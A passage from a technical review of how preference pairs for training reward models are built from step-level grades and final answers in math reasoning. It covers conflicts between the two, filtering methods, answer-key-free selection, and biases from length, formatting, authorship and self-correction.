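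Wang and colleagues also tried rewarding good critiques that came with a wrong verdict. This version averaged 62.8 percent accuracy over seven test sets, compared with 61.6 percent when critiques earned no reward. The paper reports an average of 64.8 percent for the full method, which withholds the critique reward after a wrong verdict, but the seven scores listed average 63.4 percent. Withholding the reward therefore seems to add about 0.6 points rather than 2.

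The answer-first rule fails when bad reasoning often leads to the right answer. *Beyond Correctness* (Ye, Yu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a model must find the fewest weighings that will identify a counterfeit among four coins of 1, 2, 3 and 5 grams. The model starts by weighing the 1- and 2-gram coins against the 3- and 5-gram coins. Those sides would not balance even if every coin were genuine, so the model's deductions from the result are worthless. It still gives the correct answer, 2. The rule would prefer this solution to a careful argument that slips at the end and answers 3.

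### Putting the steps first

Giving step grades priority over final answers makes sense when people have to rely on the reasoning. A teacher marking the pen problem would probably give C more marks than B, and a lawyer can do little with a correct conclusion that the sources do not support.

Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026), in *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, use a fixed order of criteria for questions about criminal law in the Australian state of Victoria. Four language models answer each question from ten retrieved passages. If the passages contain the necessary evidence, the researchers compare two responses on these criteria, and the first difference decides:

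1. Whether the response attempts an answer.
2. Whether the passages support it.
3. Whether it is correct.
4. Whether it is complete.

If the evidence is missing, a response that declines to answer is preferred to one that attempts an answer. The researchers discarded ties, which left 1,220 pairs from 3,600 comparisons.

Like a step grade, support from the retrieved passages concerns how a response reaches its conclusion, and here it ranks above correctness. The weakness of a fixed order is that a small fault on one criterion outweighs a large fault on the next. A response counts as only "partially supported" if its main conclusion has support but a secondary claim does not. Even if its conclusion is correct, it loses to a fully supported response with an incorrect conclusion, which is possible when the passages are misleading.

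A fixed order could also be fragile, since changing one label on a high-ranked criterion can reverse a pair. That seems rare in this dataset. When Franzone and colleagues rebuilt the pairs with labels from other language models, 91.7 percent kept the same winner and 1.2 percent reversed. But these figures cover all the pairs, and pairs where support and correctness conflict may be less stable.

In mathematics, a steps-first rule can penalize a trivial fault too heavily. In the face-mask solution from Uesato and colleagues, every number is right, and the second step is wrong only because the sentence around its sum is nonsense. Suppose another solution has two sound steps and then miscalculates the total as 14 instead of 12. A steps-first rule would rank that solution higher because its first mistake comes later.

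### A correct last step is not the same as a right answer

In *LLaMA-Berry*, Zhang and colleagues rank PRM800K solutions by the grades of their last steps and use the other steps only to break ties. This rule resembles putting the answer first but doesn't match either order exactly, since a last step can be correct on its own and still give a wrong answer. For example, the last line of D, 72 + 1 = 73, is a correct sum that gives an absurd price.

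The order that the rule produces therefore depends on how graders treat the steps after a mistake. In this table, R means right and W means wrong:

| Treatment of steps after a mistake | A | B | C | D | Order under the last-step rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grade each line on its own | RRR | WRR | RRW | WRR | A, then B and D tied, then C |
| Count every later step as wrong | RRR | WWW | RRW | WWW | A, C, then B and D tied |
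| Count a later step as wrong only if it uses a false result | RRR | WRR | RRW | WWW | A, B, C, D |

If graders judge each line on its own, the rule ranks an answer of 73 dollars above an answer of 10 dollars and ties it with the correct answer of 9 dollars. If they mark everything after a mistake as wrong, B's correct final line gets a bad grade, and C ranks above B, as it would under a steps-first rule. The rule gives the same order as an answer-first rule only if graders track which results are false, so that B's later lines pass and D's fail.

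PRM800K avoids the worst of these outcomes because its labellers stopped grading at the first negative step. A last step with a positive grade therefore has no negative step before it and should state the right answer. When *LLaMA-Berry* joins such an ending to a bad first step, the result resembles B and is preferred to C. The pairs from OpenMathInstruct-1 have no step grades, so the final answer also determines which of those solutions is preferred. In practice, the training data mostly prioritise the final answer over step grades.

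The neutral grade could still lead to the wrong preference. A closing line that only repeats the answer may be graded neutral because it makes no progress. If Zhang and colleagues treated positive as better than neutral, a flawless solution with such a closing line would rank below one that has a wrong step but ends with a calculation graded positive. Their appendix does not specify how they handled this.

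### Comparing only solutions with right answers

B and C each contain a mistake that training would make more likely, so neither is a good example to copy. This is a reason to leave such pairs out, at least when they are used to train the language model directly.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning*, avoid conflicts by keeping only solutions whose final answers have been verified as right. Among the pen solutions, this leaves A and B, and A is preferred because its working is better. The researchers reason that a program can already check the answers, so the reward model should learn to judge the working. If the training data paired right answers with wrong ones, the model could reduce much of its loss by recognising wrong answers and learn less about the quality of the working.

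The researchers get their comparisons from a language model instead of step grades. The model first identifies which earlier steps each step builds on, which separates abandoned attempts from the main path to the answer. It then compares two solutions on four criteria: the efficiency and soundness of the overall structure, and the efficiency and soundness of the individual steps. To judge the individual steps, it reads only the main path. The researchers run each comparison several times, presenting the solutions in both orders, and keep only consistent verdicts. This gave them 103,000 training pairs.

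Using the resulting reward model to select solutions improved results by up to 19.3 percent, and using it in reinforcement learning improved them by up to 3.9 percent. These gains are notable because the reward model was trained on no wrong answers, yet it helped to select right ones. Good reasoning and right answers evidently share some recognisable features.

The training data contain no tidy solutions with wrong answers, so the reward model may score such solutions highly. In reinforcement learning, a program can check the answers separately, but not for new problems that have no answer key. Two of the four criteria concern efficiency, so the preferences partly reflect brevity.

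### Filtering solutions instead of pairs

Ye and colleagues filter individual solutions during reinforcement learning. Their method, PROF (process consistency filter), removes solutions whose step scores and final answers point in different directions. The language model writes more solutions than it needs, and a PRM scores their steps. Each solution then gets a consistency score:

consistency = (average step score − length penalty) × outcome

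The outcome is 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. The length penalty applies only to solutions with a single step or too many steps. PROF ranks solutions with right answers separately from those with wrong answers. It keeps the right-answer solutions with the highest step scores and the wrong-answer solutions with the lowest, and it tries to keep equal numbers of each.

Suppose it has to halve the set of pen solutions, with these invented step scores:

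| Solution | Answer | Average step score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Right | 0.93 | Keep |
| B | Right | 0.72 | Remove |
| C | Wrong | 0.75 | Remove |
| D | Wrong | 0.40 | Keep |

The filter removes both members of the conflicting pair. The language model then learns from A and D. Their reward depends only on their final answers, so the step scores affect only which solutions the model learns from.

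Read literally, the paper's pseudocode would keep C instead of D, because it multiplies the scores of wrong answers by −1 and then keeps the lowest. This is probably a mistake, since the abstract and main text both describe keeping wrong answers with weak steps.

Ye and colleagues compared PROF with GRPO, a standard form of reinforcement learning that compares each solution's reward with the average for the same problem. They tried one version of PROF that filters both groups by step score, and another that does so only for right answers and discards wrong answers at random. They also tried adding the step scores to the reward. Average accuracy over five sets of mathematics problems was:

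| Language model | GRPO, answers only | Step scores added to reward | PROF, right answers only | PROF, both groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 37.2% | 35.3% | 40.2% | 39.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.9% | 47.3% | 50.6% | 51.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 23.6% | 15.7% | 25.4% | 22.7% |

Filtering only the right answers by step score beat plain GRPO for all three models. Filtering both groups did best for the 7-billion-parameter model but fell below plain GRPO for Llama. The PRM was trained on data from Qwen models, so it may have been less accurate on Llama's solutions. Removing solutions like B seems to matter more than removing solutions like C. In a further test, filtering only the wrong answers did worse than either version in the table.

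Some of these gains are fragile. For the 7-billion-parameter model, filtering only the right answers slightly lowered accuracy on four of the five test sets. Average accuracy rose because accuracy on the fifth, the 30 problems of AIME 2024, went from 20.6 to 24.8 percent. PROF also uses extra compute to generate and score solutions that it then discards. When Ye and colleagues compared the methods using equal compute, the version of PROF that filters both groups still scored almost 2 points higher than GRPO.

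The filter also discards many sound solutions and keeps some flawed ones. Ye and colleagues had the language model Claude check solutions that the 7-billion-parameter model produced before reinforcement learning. Claude found flawed reasoning in 26.3 percent of those with right answers. Discarding the half with the lowest step scores removed 65.9 percent of the flawed solutions, whereas discarding half at random would remove about 50 percent. Out of 1,000 solutions with right answers, the filter would discard 173 flawed and 327 sound ones, and 18 percent of the remainder would be flawed, down from 26 percent.

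Claude found flaws in 6 percent of the trained PROF model's correct answers on the test problems and in 8 percent of the trained GRPO model's. The difference favors PROF but is small, and it depends on one language model's judgment.

### Choosing without an answer key

When a reward model selects an answer to a new problem, the correct answer is unknown, so a rule that prioritizes the final answer over step grades has to estimate it. Uesato and colleagues do this by weighted voting. They add up the reward model's scores for all solutions that give the same final answer, choose the answer with the highest total, and then take the highest-scoring solution that gives it.

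Suppose the pen solutions score 0.81 for A, 0.26 for B and 0.34 for C. If only B and C are available, C wins and the user gets the wrong price. Voting adds the scores of solutions with the same final answer, so a second solution like B would bring the total for 9 dollars to 0.52, which beats 0.34. With A in the set, 9 dollars also has the highest total, and the method returns A rather than B. On GSM8K, voting reduced wrong final answers by about 1 percentage point compared with picking the highest-scoring solution. It does not help when the language model repeatedly makes the same mistake, because the scores for the wrong answer then add up too.

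Another option is to score the answer and the steps separately and combine the results. *Scaling Evaluation-Time Compute with Reasoning Models as Evaluators* (2025) uses language models that reason at length before giving a verdict. The grader examines the whole solution once to judge whether its answer is right, then examines each step. The final score is

score = α × (answer score) + (1 − α) × (combined step score)

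with α (alpha) set at 0.5. Suppose B and C have combined step scores of 0.26 and 0.34. If the grader gives their answers 0.90 and 0.20, B wins by 0.58 to 0.27. If it is unsure about the answers and gives them 0.50 and 0.45, C wins by 0.395 to 0.38. A weighted average therefore lets confidence decide the conflict, whereas a fixed order ignores how large the differences are.

The paper tested this by choosing the best of eight solutions from three language models on seven sets of problems in mathematics, science and programming. The average accuracies were:

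| Grader | Answer score only | Step scores only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 48.7% | 48.3% | 50.1% |
| 32 billion parameters | 51.1% | 50.3% | 52.0% |

Combining the two scores adds only 0.9 to 1.4 points over using the better one alone, but the gain appears for both graders. The scores evidently contain somewhat different information, even though the same language model produces both.

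### What happens if the wrong answer is preferred

A steps-first rule sometimes ranks a solution with a wrong answer above one with a right answer. In *Decomposing the Delta*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested how much such pairs harm a language model trained on them with DPO. They took a 4-billion-parameter model's solutions to 3,500 mathematics problems and built four sets of pairs, one for each combination of right and wrong answers in the preferred and rejected solutions. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model separately on each set. Before training, that model scored about 71.1 percent in mathematics and averaged 56.65 percent on the two benchmarks for other sciences.

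| Preferred answer | Rejected answer | Mathematics | Science and related subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | 73.0% | 57.26% |
| Right | Right | Between 71.9% and 73.0% | 56.72% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 71.9% | 57.09% |
| Wrong | Right | Between 71.9% and 73.0% | 56.63% |

Preferring right answers to wrong ones, the usual choice, gave the best scores in both mathematics and the other subjects. But all four sets improved the mathematics score, including the one that always preferred a wrong answer to a right one. That set did not change the score in the other subjects, so the paper's finding that all four combinations improve scores holds only for mathematics.

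Lee, Zhou and colleagues conclude that much of what the model learns comes from the quality of the reasoning rather than whether the answer is right. The four-way test does not show this directly, because the researchers did not choose the preferred solutions for better reasoning. It is also odd that the model improved both when trained to prefer right answers over wrong ones and when trained to prefer wrong over right. Part of the improvement may come from something common to all the runs, such as keeping the best-performing version of the model from each one, which tends to raise every score a little. A run with randomly assigned preferences would show how much of the gain comes from such shared factors.

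Two other experiments in the paper give better support for the role of reasoning. In one, the researchers always preferred a 7-billion-parameter model's solution to a 3-billion-parameter model's, without checking either answer. This worked about as well as using pairs of verified right and wrong answers from DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model.

In the other, a language model rated both solutions in each pair on five aspects of reasoning, including whether each step follows from the one before. Training on the 5,000 pairs with the largest difference in a given aspect gave about the same accuracy as training on all 16,500. Choosing pairs by the difference in how well their steps follow from each other was the most consistently useful. But that aspect is hard to separate from the quality of the overall plan, because the two shared 87 percent of their top 1,000 pairs.

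The four-way test suggests that when step grades and final answers conflict, preferring the solution with the better step grades in a few pairs would do little harm to a capable language model trained with DPO. A reward model can tolerate fewer such pairs. If it learned only from pairs that label the wrong answer as preferred, it would learn to select wrong answers.

### How often the labels conflict

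A conflict requires a right answer with a wrong step, so the rate of trace errors limits how common conflicts can be. Let e be the share of right answers that contain a wrong step. Let q be the chance that a solution with a wrong answer gets further before its first mistake than one of these flawed right answers. The share of right-against-wrong pairs that conflict is then roughly

conflict rate = e × q

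If q is one half and e is 26 percent, as in the solutions that Claude checked for Ye and colleagues, 13 percent of the pairs conflict. If e is 4 percent instead, 2 percent do.

Estimates of e vary widely. Uesato and colleagues had people check 200 solutions with right answers from each of ten models on GSM8K. Between 3.4 and 19.8 percent contained an error, depending on how the model was trained and how its answers were selected. Wang and colleagues report that right answers with invalid reasoning were extremely rare on MATH-500. But when three models judged which of two responses was better, 26 to 44 percent of their right verdicts came with flawed critiques.

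Much of this variation comes from how easily a model can reach the right answer by bad reasoning. Let α now be the chance that a model's working is sound, and ε (epsilon) the chance that flawed working still reaches the right answer. Ye and colleagues give the total chance of a right answer as approximately α + ε(1 − α), assuming that sound working always succeeds. The flawed share of right answers is therefore

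e = ε(1 − α) / (α + ε(1 − α))

Some invented values show how much this can change:

| Task | α | ε | Right answers with flawed working |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy problem, open answer | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.6% |
| Hard problem, open answer | 0.1 | 0.05 | 31% |
| Four possible answers | 0.5 | 0.25 | 20% |
| Two possible answers | 0.5 | 0.50 | 33% |

Wang and colleagues attribute their results to how easily a model can guess the right answer. Guessing rarely works on a mathematics problem, which has many possible answers, but it often works when a model is choosing between two responses. By the same reasoning, a model could guess the answer to the coin puzzle, which is almost certainly a small whole number.

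The second row of the table shows why trace errors can be common even when lucky answers are rare. If a model seldom solves a problem properly, the few lucky successes make up a large share of its right answers. This helps reconcile the 26 percent that Ye and colleagues found with the very low rate on MATH-500, because their figure comes from a model that had not yet been trained with reinforcement learning and solved only 42 percent of MATH-500 problems. Conflicts should therefore be most common on problems near the limit of a model's ability.

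Trace error rates also depend on how strict the graders are. For the GSM8K model with the most trace errors, the rate is 7.9 percent if both annotators have to object to a solution and 31.7 percent if one objection is enough. The 19.8 percent figure is the average of the two. Wang and colleagues also grade critiques strictly. They count a critique as flawed if it raises only minor points or misses the main ones in the human critique, so some flawed critiques may contain no false statements.

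Automatic graders sometimes flag mistakes in steps that are sound. In *Scaling Evaluation-Time Compute with Reasoning Models as Evaluators*, solutions in which every step passed usually had correct answers, with false-positive rates of 3.8 and 3.5 percent for graders of different sizes. But checking each step also rejected more solutions with correct answers than judging the solution as a whole. Only some of those rejected solutions contain real mistakes, so counting them all as flawed would overstate how often flawed reasoning leads to a correct answer.

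Hard rollout labels have the opposite fault of hiding most conflicts. They would probably mark all of B's steps as correct and C's last step as incorrect, so the step grades and final answers would both favour B, and the pair would enter the training data as a case of agreement.

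## What biases do these preferences carry?

A set of preference pairs is biased if a feature other than solution quality helps predict which solution is preferred. For example, if the preferred solution is usually longer, a reward model can lower its loss by giving long solutions high scores, without learning much mathematics.

Researchers have measured biases in length, formatting and self-correction, mostly in general preference data rather than in pairs built from step grades. What human graders know and which solutions they are given to grade may also introduce biases, but this is inferred from how researchers collected the data.

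### What graders know and like

PRM800K's labellers could see the right answer, so they knew that most of the second-phase solutions contained a mistake. Someone who expects a mistake may reject a step that is unusual but valid. The first-error convention makes this worse, because grading stops at that step and the real mistake later in the solution is never graded.

Graders may also favour methods they know. PRM800K's negative grade covers steps that are unreasonable or hard to verify, and an unfamiliar method can look like both. Quality control may have strengthened this bias, because Lightman and colleagues judged labellers against the researchers' own grades and used the results to write teaching material on common mistakes. This probably made the grades more consistent, but it would also have passed on any dislike the researchers had for a valid method. Withholding reference solutions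 works against the bias, whereas DeepMind's annotators could see a reference solution that used one particular method.

How much graders are influenced by knowing the final answer or by their familiarity with a method is unknown, but experiments could measure both effects. To test the first, researchers could give the same solutions to two groups of graders and show the final answer to only one group. To test the second, they could ask people to grade two correct solutions to the same problem, one using a common method and the other an uncommon one.

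### Convincing mistakes from a single model

One language model wrote all the solutions in PRM800K, except for occasional steps that labellers supplied in the first phase. This is an advantage because a reward model cannot tell right steps from wrong ones by recognising their source.

OpenAI chose convincing wrong solutions for the second phase, which could bias a reward model trained on the labels. If the PRM that picked them gave higher scores to a confident tone or neat algebra, solutions with those features are overrepresented among the failures, and a new reward model could learn to score them lower. The few solutions with right answers were not selected this way, so they may also differ in style.

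Pairs of whole solutions are more exposed to style bias than grades for individual steps. Most steps in a convincing wrong solution are correct, so its style appears alongside many positive grades and only one negative. Ivison and colleagues paired right solutions from the second phase with wrong ones, so each solution got a single label. Any difference in style between the right and wrong solutions then helps to predict the winner.

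Lightman and colleagues thought PRM800K was too heavily weighted towards wrong answers to train an ORM on it alone. Mixing in randomly chosen solutions did not improve their ORM. Both points concern the balance of right and wrong answers and are little evidence about style. Their PRM also did well on newly released exam questions, but the same generator model wrote those solutions, so the result does not show how the PRM would score another writer's solutions. A better test would be to reword solutions without changing the mathematics and measure how much the scores change.

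### Solutions that recover from a mistake

Newer language models often notice a mistake and correct it, but the first-error convention gives them no credit for this. *Beyond the First Error* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2025) proposes two rules for the steps after a mistake, much like those in *AudioProcessBench*. A step that builds on the mistake counts as wrong ("error propagation"), while one that corrects it or starts a sound new approach counts as right ("error cessation").

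Consider a fifth solution to the pen problem, E, which begins like D but recovers:

| Step of solution E | First-error convention | Propagation and cessation rules |
|---|---|---|
| 12 × 3 = 36 groups | Wrong | Wrong |
| 36 × 2 = 72 | Wrong | Wrong |
| 72 dollars is far too much; divide instead: 12 ÷ 3 = 4 groups | Wrong | Right |
| 4 × 2 = 8 | Wrong | Right |
| 8 + 1 = 9 | Wrong | Right |

Preferring the solution that gets further before its first mistake ranks E below C, which gives the wrong price, and ties E with D, which never recovers.

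To see whether existing PRMs have this bias, Yang and colleagues collected two sets of solutions, all with right final answers. In one set every step was correct. In the other, each solution contained a mistake and then corrected it. The table gives the share of solutions that three PRMs judged to be correct:

| PRM | No mistakes | Mistake, then correction |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 98% | 88% |
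| Skywork-PRM-7B | 93% | 59% |
| MathShepherd-7B | 79% | 27% |

The bias is therefore real, but its size varies from 10 to 52 points. Some of the gap may have other causes, because solutions with corrections tend to be longer and to come from harder problems. A PRM that often rejects sound steps has more chances to do so in a long solution.

As a remedy, Yang and colleagues had a reasoning model grade steps under the two rules and trained a 7-billion-parameter PRM on 1.7 million examples. This PRM reached 81.6 percent in best-of-64 on MATH-500, compared with 77.8 percent for the next-best PRM. On AIME 2024, it tied with MathShepherd-7B, with each solving eight of the 30 problems. All the PRMs in this comparison used the last-step score, which suits some better than others.

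A more controlled test used the same solutions, with about a million steps, and changed only the labels. The PRM trained on the new labels selected a correct answer 78.6 percent of the time, compared with 76.0 percent for the one trained on rollout labels. The gap was wider when a Llama model wrote the solutions, at 51.8 versus 43.6 percent. But the new labels came from a judge model instead of rollouts and also followed different grading rules. Testing a judge that followed the first-error convention would show how much the rules themselves contribute.

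### When both answers are right, the direct one wins

Preferences between whole solutions can also discourage self-correction. Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025), in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, took 50 questions from MATH and LiveBench, a set of regularly updated test questions. For each question they chose two correct answers, one that backtracks and one that goes straight to the result. Gemini 2.0 Pro, acting as the annotator, preferred the direct answer in a substantial majority of cases, both with standard labelling instructions and with a short request to pick the better response. The experiment did not include human annotators, whose preferences may differ.

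The preference is reasonable for any one pair. When Zhao and colleagues examined answers by the reasoning model DeepSeek R1, they found that most of its backtracking served no purpose. The harm appears only across many problems, as in this invented example, where each number is the value of an answer:

| Problem | Direct answer | Answer that checks itself | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy problem 1 | 1.0 | 0.9 | Direct |
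| Easy problem 2 | 1.0 | 0.9 | Direct |
| Hard problem | 0.0 | 0.9 | Self-checking |
| Total | 2.0 | 2.7 | Direct, by two to one |

A model that cannot tell in advance which problems are hard should check its work on all of them. But the direct style wins most comparisons, and training on them favors it because they record only which answer won, not by how much. Zhao and colleagues prove more generally that even with unlimited, error-free comparisons, there is always some goal for which training on comparisons alone falls well short of the best result the model could reach. The ratio of the best result to the one training achieves grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of ways the model can answer.

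They suggest instructing annotators not to penalise backtracking, or to call a tie unless one answer is much better. They also suggest collecting a few absolute scores, for example by flagging very poor responses. In theory, this can keep the shortfall within a constant factor even if the number of scores grows only with the square of a logarithm.

Although graders can undervalue useful corrections, in other settings they can favor rethinking or retrying too much. Chen, Wang and colleagues, in *From Mathematical Reasoning to Code*, give an example in which a PRM assigns higher scores to responses in which the model rethinks its approach. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Agents via Planning*, studied models that use software tools and found that language-model judges often reward a retry even when it exactly repeats the failed call.

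### Differences in length and author

Pairing adds its own biases, because the two solutions can differ in ways unrelated to their quality, such as how they divide their working into lines. If C had split its first calculation over two lines, its mistake would come at step 4 instead of step 3, and a rule that counts the steps before the first mistake would rank C higher for the same mathematics. The product of step scores has the opposite effect, since it penalises extra lines. How often the effect on the counting rule changes a winner is unknown.

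A solution's authorship is a stronger clue. The mathematics subset of RewardBench, a widely used test of reward models, pairs human reference solutions with wrong solutions written by a model. A reward model can therefore pass by preferring human writing, without checking any of the steps. The paper that introduced RewardMATH, a later test, criticises this difference in presentation and the reliance on a single comparison per problem. RewardMATH compares one right solution with several wrong ones.

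The same problem arises when one model always writes the preferred answer and another always writes the rejected one. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, work out how much a single feature then gives away. Let p_c be the share of the preferred model's answers that have the feature, and p_r the share for the rejected model. If the two models write independently, somebody who looks only at that feature can pick the winner with accuracy

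accuracy = 1/2 + 1/2 × |p_c − p_r|

If one model uses bold type in 90 percent of its answers and the other in 30 percent, bold type alone identifies the winner 80 percent of the time. Collecting more pairs from the same two models does not help, because the gap in their use of bold type stays the same.

Curci and colleagues measured length in several datasets that all used the same general prompts, which include mathematics and coding:

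| Preferred and rejected answers | Preferred answer is longer | Median difference in characters |
|---|---|---|
| Several models, ranked by a judge | 55.3% | 64 |
| Qwen3-4B over Qwen3-0.6B | 81.7% | 510 |
| Qwen3-32B over Qwen3-0.6B | 81.5% | 524 |
| Gemma2-27B over Gemma2-9B | 87.0% | 723 |
| OLMo2-7B over OLMo2-1B | 47.7% | 0 |
| OLMo2-32B over OLMo2-1B | 43.8% | −8 |

The OLMo2 pairs differ in formatting, even though they look harmless by this measure. On GSM8K problems, the researchers trained a simple classifier on features such as bold type and hash marks, but not length. It separated preferred from rejected answers with an AUROC of 83 percent for one OLMo2 pair and 100 percent for another pair of models. AUROC is the chance that the classifier scores a random preferred answer above a random rejected one, so 50 percent is guessing.

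DPO on the original dataset, which used several models and a judge, raised a small OLMo2 model's GSM8K score by 6.3 points, while the single-pair datasets raised it by 0.5 points on average. During training, the models also learned to predict the winners of single-pair data about 27 percent more accurately, which fits the idea that they had found a shortcut. This evidence is indirect because Curci and colleagues did not remove the formatting differences to see whether performance recovered, and the judge may have produced better labels anyway.

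These results also make an experiment in *Decomposing the Delta* harder to interpret. Lee, Zhou and colleagues always preferred a 7-billion-parameter model's solutions to a 3-billion-parameter model's. The improvement may come from better reasoning, but the trained model could also have learned the larger model's style. Pairs in which the same model wrote both solutions avoid this problem.

### Using several generators

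If several models write the answers, and each model's answers are sometimes preferred and sometimes rejected, style becomes a weaker clue to which answer is preferred. Curci and colleagues tested this with nine models, sorted into three tiers by benchmark results. For each prompt, they drew two models from different tiers and labeled the higher-tier answer as preferred, without using a judge.

Three of the four models improved more with tiers than with single pairs. The average gain over seven benchmarks rose from 0.55 to 1.45 points for Qwen2-1.5B, from 0.82 to 2.00 for Gemma2-2B, and from 0.15 to 0.54 for Qwen1.5-4B. Mistral-7B did not benefit. All four stayed well below the results from the judged dataset. Using tiers also leaves some bias in place, since a top-tier model is always on the preferred side and a bottom-tier model is always on the rejected side.

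For step-graded data, mixing generators would require grading solutions from several models and then checking that each model's solutions are preferred about as often as they are rejected. A stronger model's solutions will still be preferred more often because they are better. Pairing solutions only with others from the same model removes that imbalance but leaves fewer possible pairs.

### Balancing pairs by length

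Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, tried to remove length from the training data directly. They balanced the pairs so that the preferred answer was longer by a given amount as often as it was shorter by that amount. Their three datasets contained answers to general questions (WebGPT), answers to technical questions (Stack) and synthetic conversations (RLCD). Another version used data augmentation instead, adding new pairs to the training set. The table gives each reward model's accuracy, followed by the correlation between its scores and length:

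| Training data | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original pairs | 61.5%, 0.72 | 70.0%, 0.55 | 80.0%, 0.67 |
| Balanced by length | 52.6%, −0.13 | 61.9%, −0.09 | 73.1%, 0.62 |
| Augmented | 62.5%, 0.35 | 72.6%, 0.37 | 80.0%, 0.43 |

Balancing removed nearly all the correlation in two datasets but lowered accuracy by 7 to 9 points in all three. On WebGPT, the balanced reward model did little better than chance. Some of the lost accuracy may have come from a preference for length, which raises scores on a test set where longer answers tend to win. The RLCD result is harder to explain, because the correlation barely fell even though the pairs were balanced. Augmentation reduced the correlation less in two of the datasets, but accuracy stayed the same or rose slightly.

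Singhal and colleagues found that the longer answer in these datasets was preferred only slightly more often than not, yet the reward models' scores correlated strongly with length. A reward model can therefore amplify a small bias in its training pairs.

### Correcting the scores afterwards

Length can also be dealt with after training. Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, estimate the score that a reward model typically gives to answers of a certain length, and subtract it. The corrected difference between two answers is

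(score of A − score of B) − (typical score at A's length − typical score at B's length)

Suppose answer A has 600 characters and scores 2.0, while answer B has 300 characters and scores 1.6. If answers of about 600 characters typically score 1.5 and those of about 300 score 0.8, length accounts for a lead of 0.7. A leads by 0.4, so the corrected difference is −0.3 and B ranks higher. The typical scores come from a regression that gives the most weight to answers of similar length. The correction needs no new labels and took 30 seconds for 300,000 scores on one processor.

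Huang and colleagues applied the method to 33 general reward models, none of them PRMs, and tested them on RewardBench. The best version, which first subtracts a fixed penalty for each character, raised accuracy by 3.11 points on average, though four models got worse, by about a point at most. The average strength of the correlation between score and length fell from 0.29 to 0.02. Correcting for formatting (headings, lists and bold type) in the same way raised accuracy by up to 1.86 points on average.

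However, RewardBench is itself imbalanced. A plain penalty on length also raised scores there, which could mean that reward models overvalue length or that the benchmark's preferred answers tend to be short. Huang and colleagues partly address this by using corrected scores to choose training pairs for DPO. The resulting models' win rates were about 7 to 9.5 percentage points higher on a benchmark that adjusts for length.

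The method assumes that length is unrelated to true quality, which is doubtful in mathematics, where a solution may be long because the model took a wrong approach. Hard problems also produce long solutions and low scores, so a regression across all problems would partly correct for difficulty instead of length. Anyone applying the method to a PRM should compare solutions to the same problem and check that the corrected scores still reflect the higher risk of error in solutions with more steps.

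### Wrong solutions in the right style

Another remedy is to write wrong solutions that look like right ones. Wang and colleagues do this in Plan-RewardBench, their test of reward models for tool-using agents. They take a highly rated record of an agent's work and make a small change to the text, such as introducing an outdated constraint or weakening the reasoning after an error. They leave the tool calls and results unchanged, and discard edits that alter the length or format too noticeably. These edited records supplement natural mistakes, which make up most of the collection.

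Preferred and rejected records have similar average lengths in most categories. For difficult planning tasks with several turns, preferred records average 6,523 tokens (words or parts of words) and rejected ones 6,554. Safety refusals are an exception, with averages of 1,219 tokens for preferred records and 2,233 for rejected ones. Both averages include about 619 tokens of shared tool descriptions. Without those, the rejected records are about 2.7 times as long, so a reward model could do well in that category by choosing the shorter record.

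The best of the judges and reward models that Wang and colleagues tested reached 70 percent accuracy overall. Removing superficial clues may have made the task harder, but the records are also long and complicated. Wang and colleagues did not compare these pairs with a version without the style controls, so their benefit is plausible but unmeasured.

The method would be easy to apply to mathematics. Changing the last line of pen solution A from "8 + 1 = 9" to "8 + 1 = 10" gives C, which has the same author, length and number of steps. But if one model writes the solutions and another introduces the mistakes, a reward model may learn to recognise the second model's wording. Having the second model also make harmless changes to the preferred solutions would reduce this risk.

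### A tendency to approve steps

Several trained PRMs are also biased toward approving steps. Song, Su and colleagues (2025) tested this in *PRMBENCH* with 6,216 cases, most of which they made by having GPT-4o insert errors into correct solutions from PRM800K. Volunteers checked a tenth of the cases and found over 92 percent of the changes correct. The average solution has 13.4 steps, of which 2.1 are wrong, so a PRM that approved every step would judge about 84 percent of them correctly. Song and colleagues therefore use a score that gives weight to finding errors.

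One category contains only correct steps, in different solutions to the same problem. The open PRMs averaged 95.3 on it, but only 60.0 on the categories that test for contradictions, false statements and similar errors. A tendency to approve steps would produce this pattern. The PRMs rarely rejected a correct alternative solution, which is some evidence that they accept unfamiliar methods, but a PRM that approved everything would also pass that test.

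Yang and colleagues provide a more direct measure, from 800 solutions whose steps they graded with the help of OpenAI's o1 model and people:

| PRM | Correct steps that it approved | Approved steps that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on Math-Shepherd's data | 99.4% | 61.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 97.2% | 63.4% |
| Trained on PRM800K | 96.3% | 64.0% |
| Yang and colleagues' PRM | 80.6% | 85.0% |
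| MathShepherd-7B | 37.6% | 86.3% |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 35.1% | 93.6% |

The first three PRMs approve nearly every correct step, but more than a third of the steps they approve are wrong. MathShepherd-7B and Skywork-PRM-7B instead reject most of the correct steps. The PRM from Yang and colleagues is the most balanced, but its training labels follow the same rules as the test, which gives it an advantage.

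This also affects how to interpret the self-correction results. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B lost only 10 points on solutions that recover from a mistake, perhaps because it often missed the mistake. MathShepherd-7B lost 52 points, but it rejects many sound steps in any solution.

The labels alone do not determine whether a PRM tends to approve or reject steps, since the two models associated with Math-Shepherd are at opposite ends of the range. The cut-off between "right" and "wrong" probably matters too, and choosing it on a separate set of graded steps is an easy remedy. In best-of-N, a tendency to approve does little harm if it raises all scores by similar amounts, because the ranking stays the same. It does more harm when developers use a PRM's verdicts to build new preference pairs, since a missed mistake can make a flawed solution the preferred one.

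### A preference for similar reasoning

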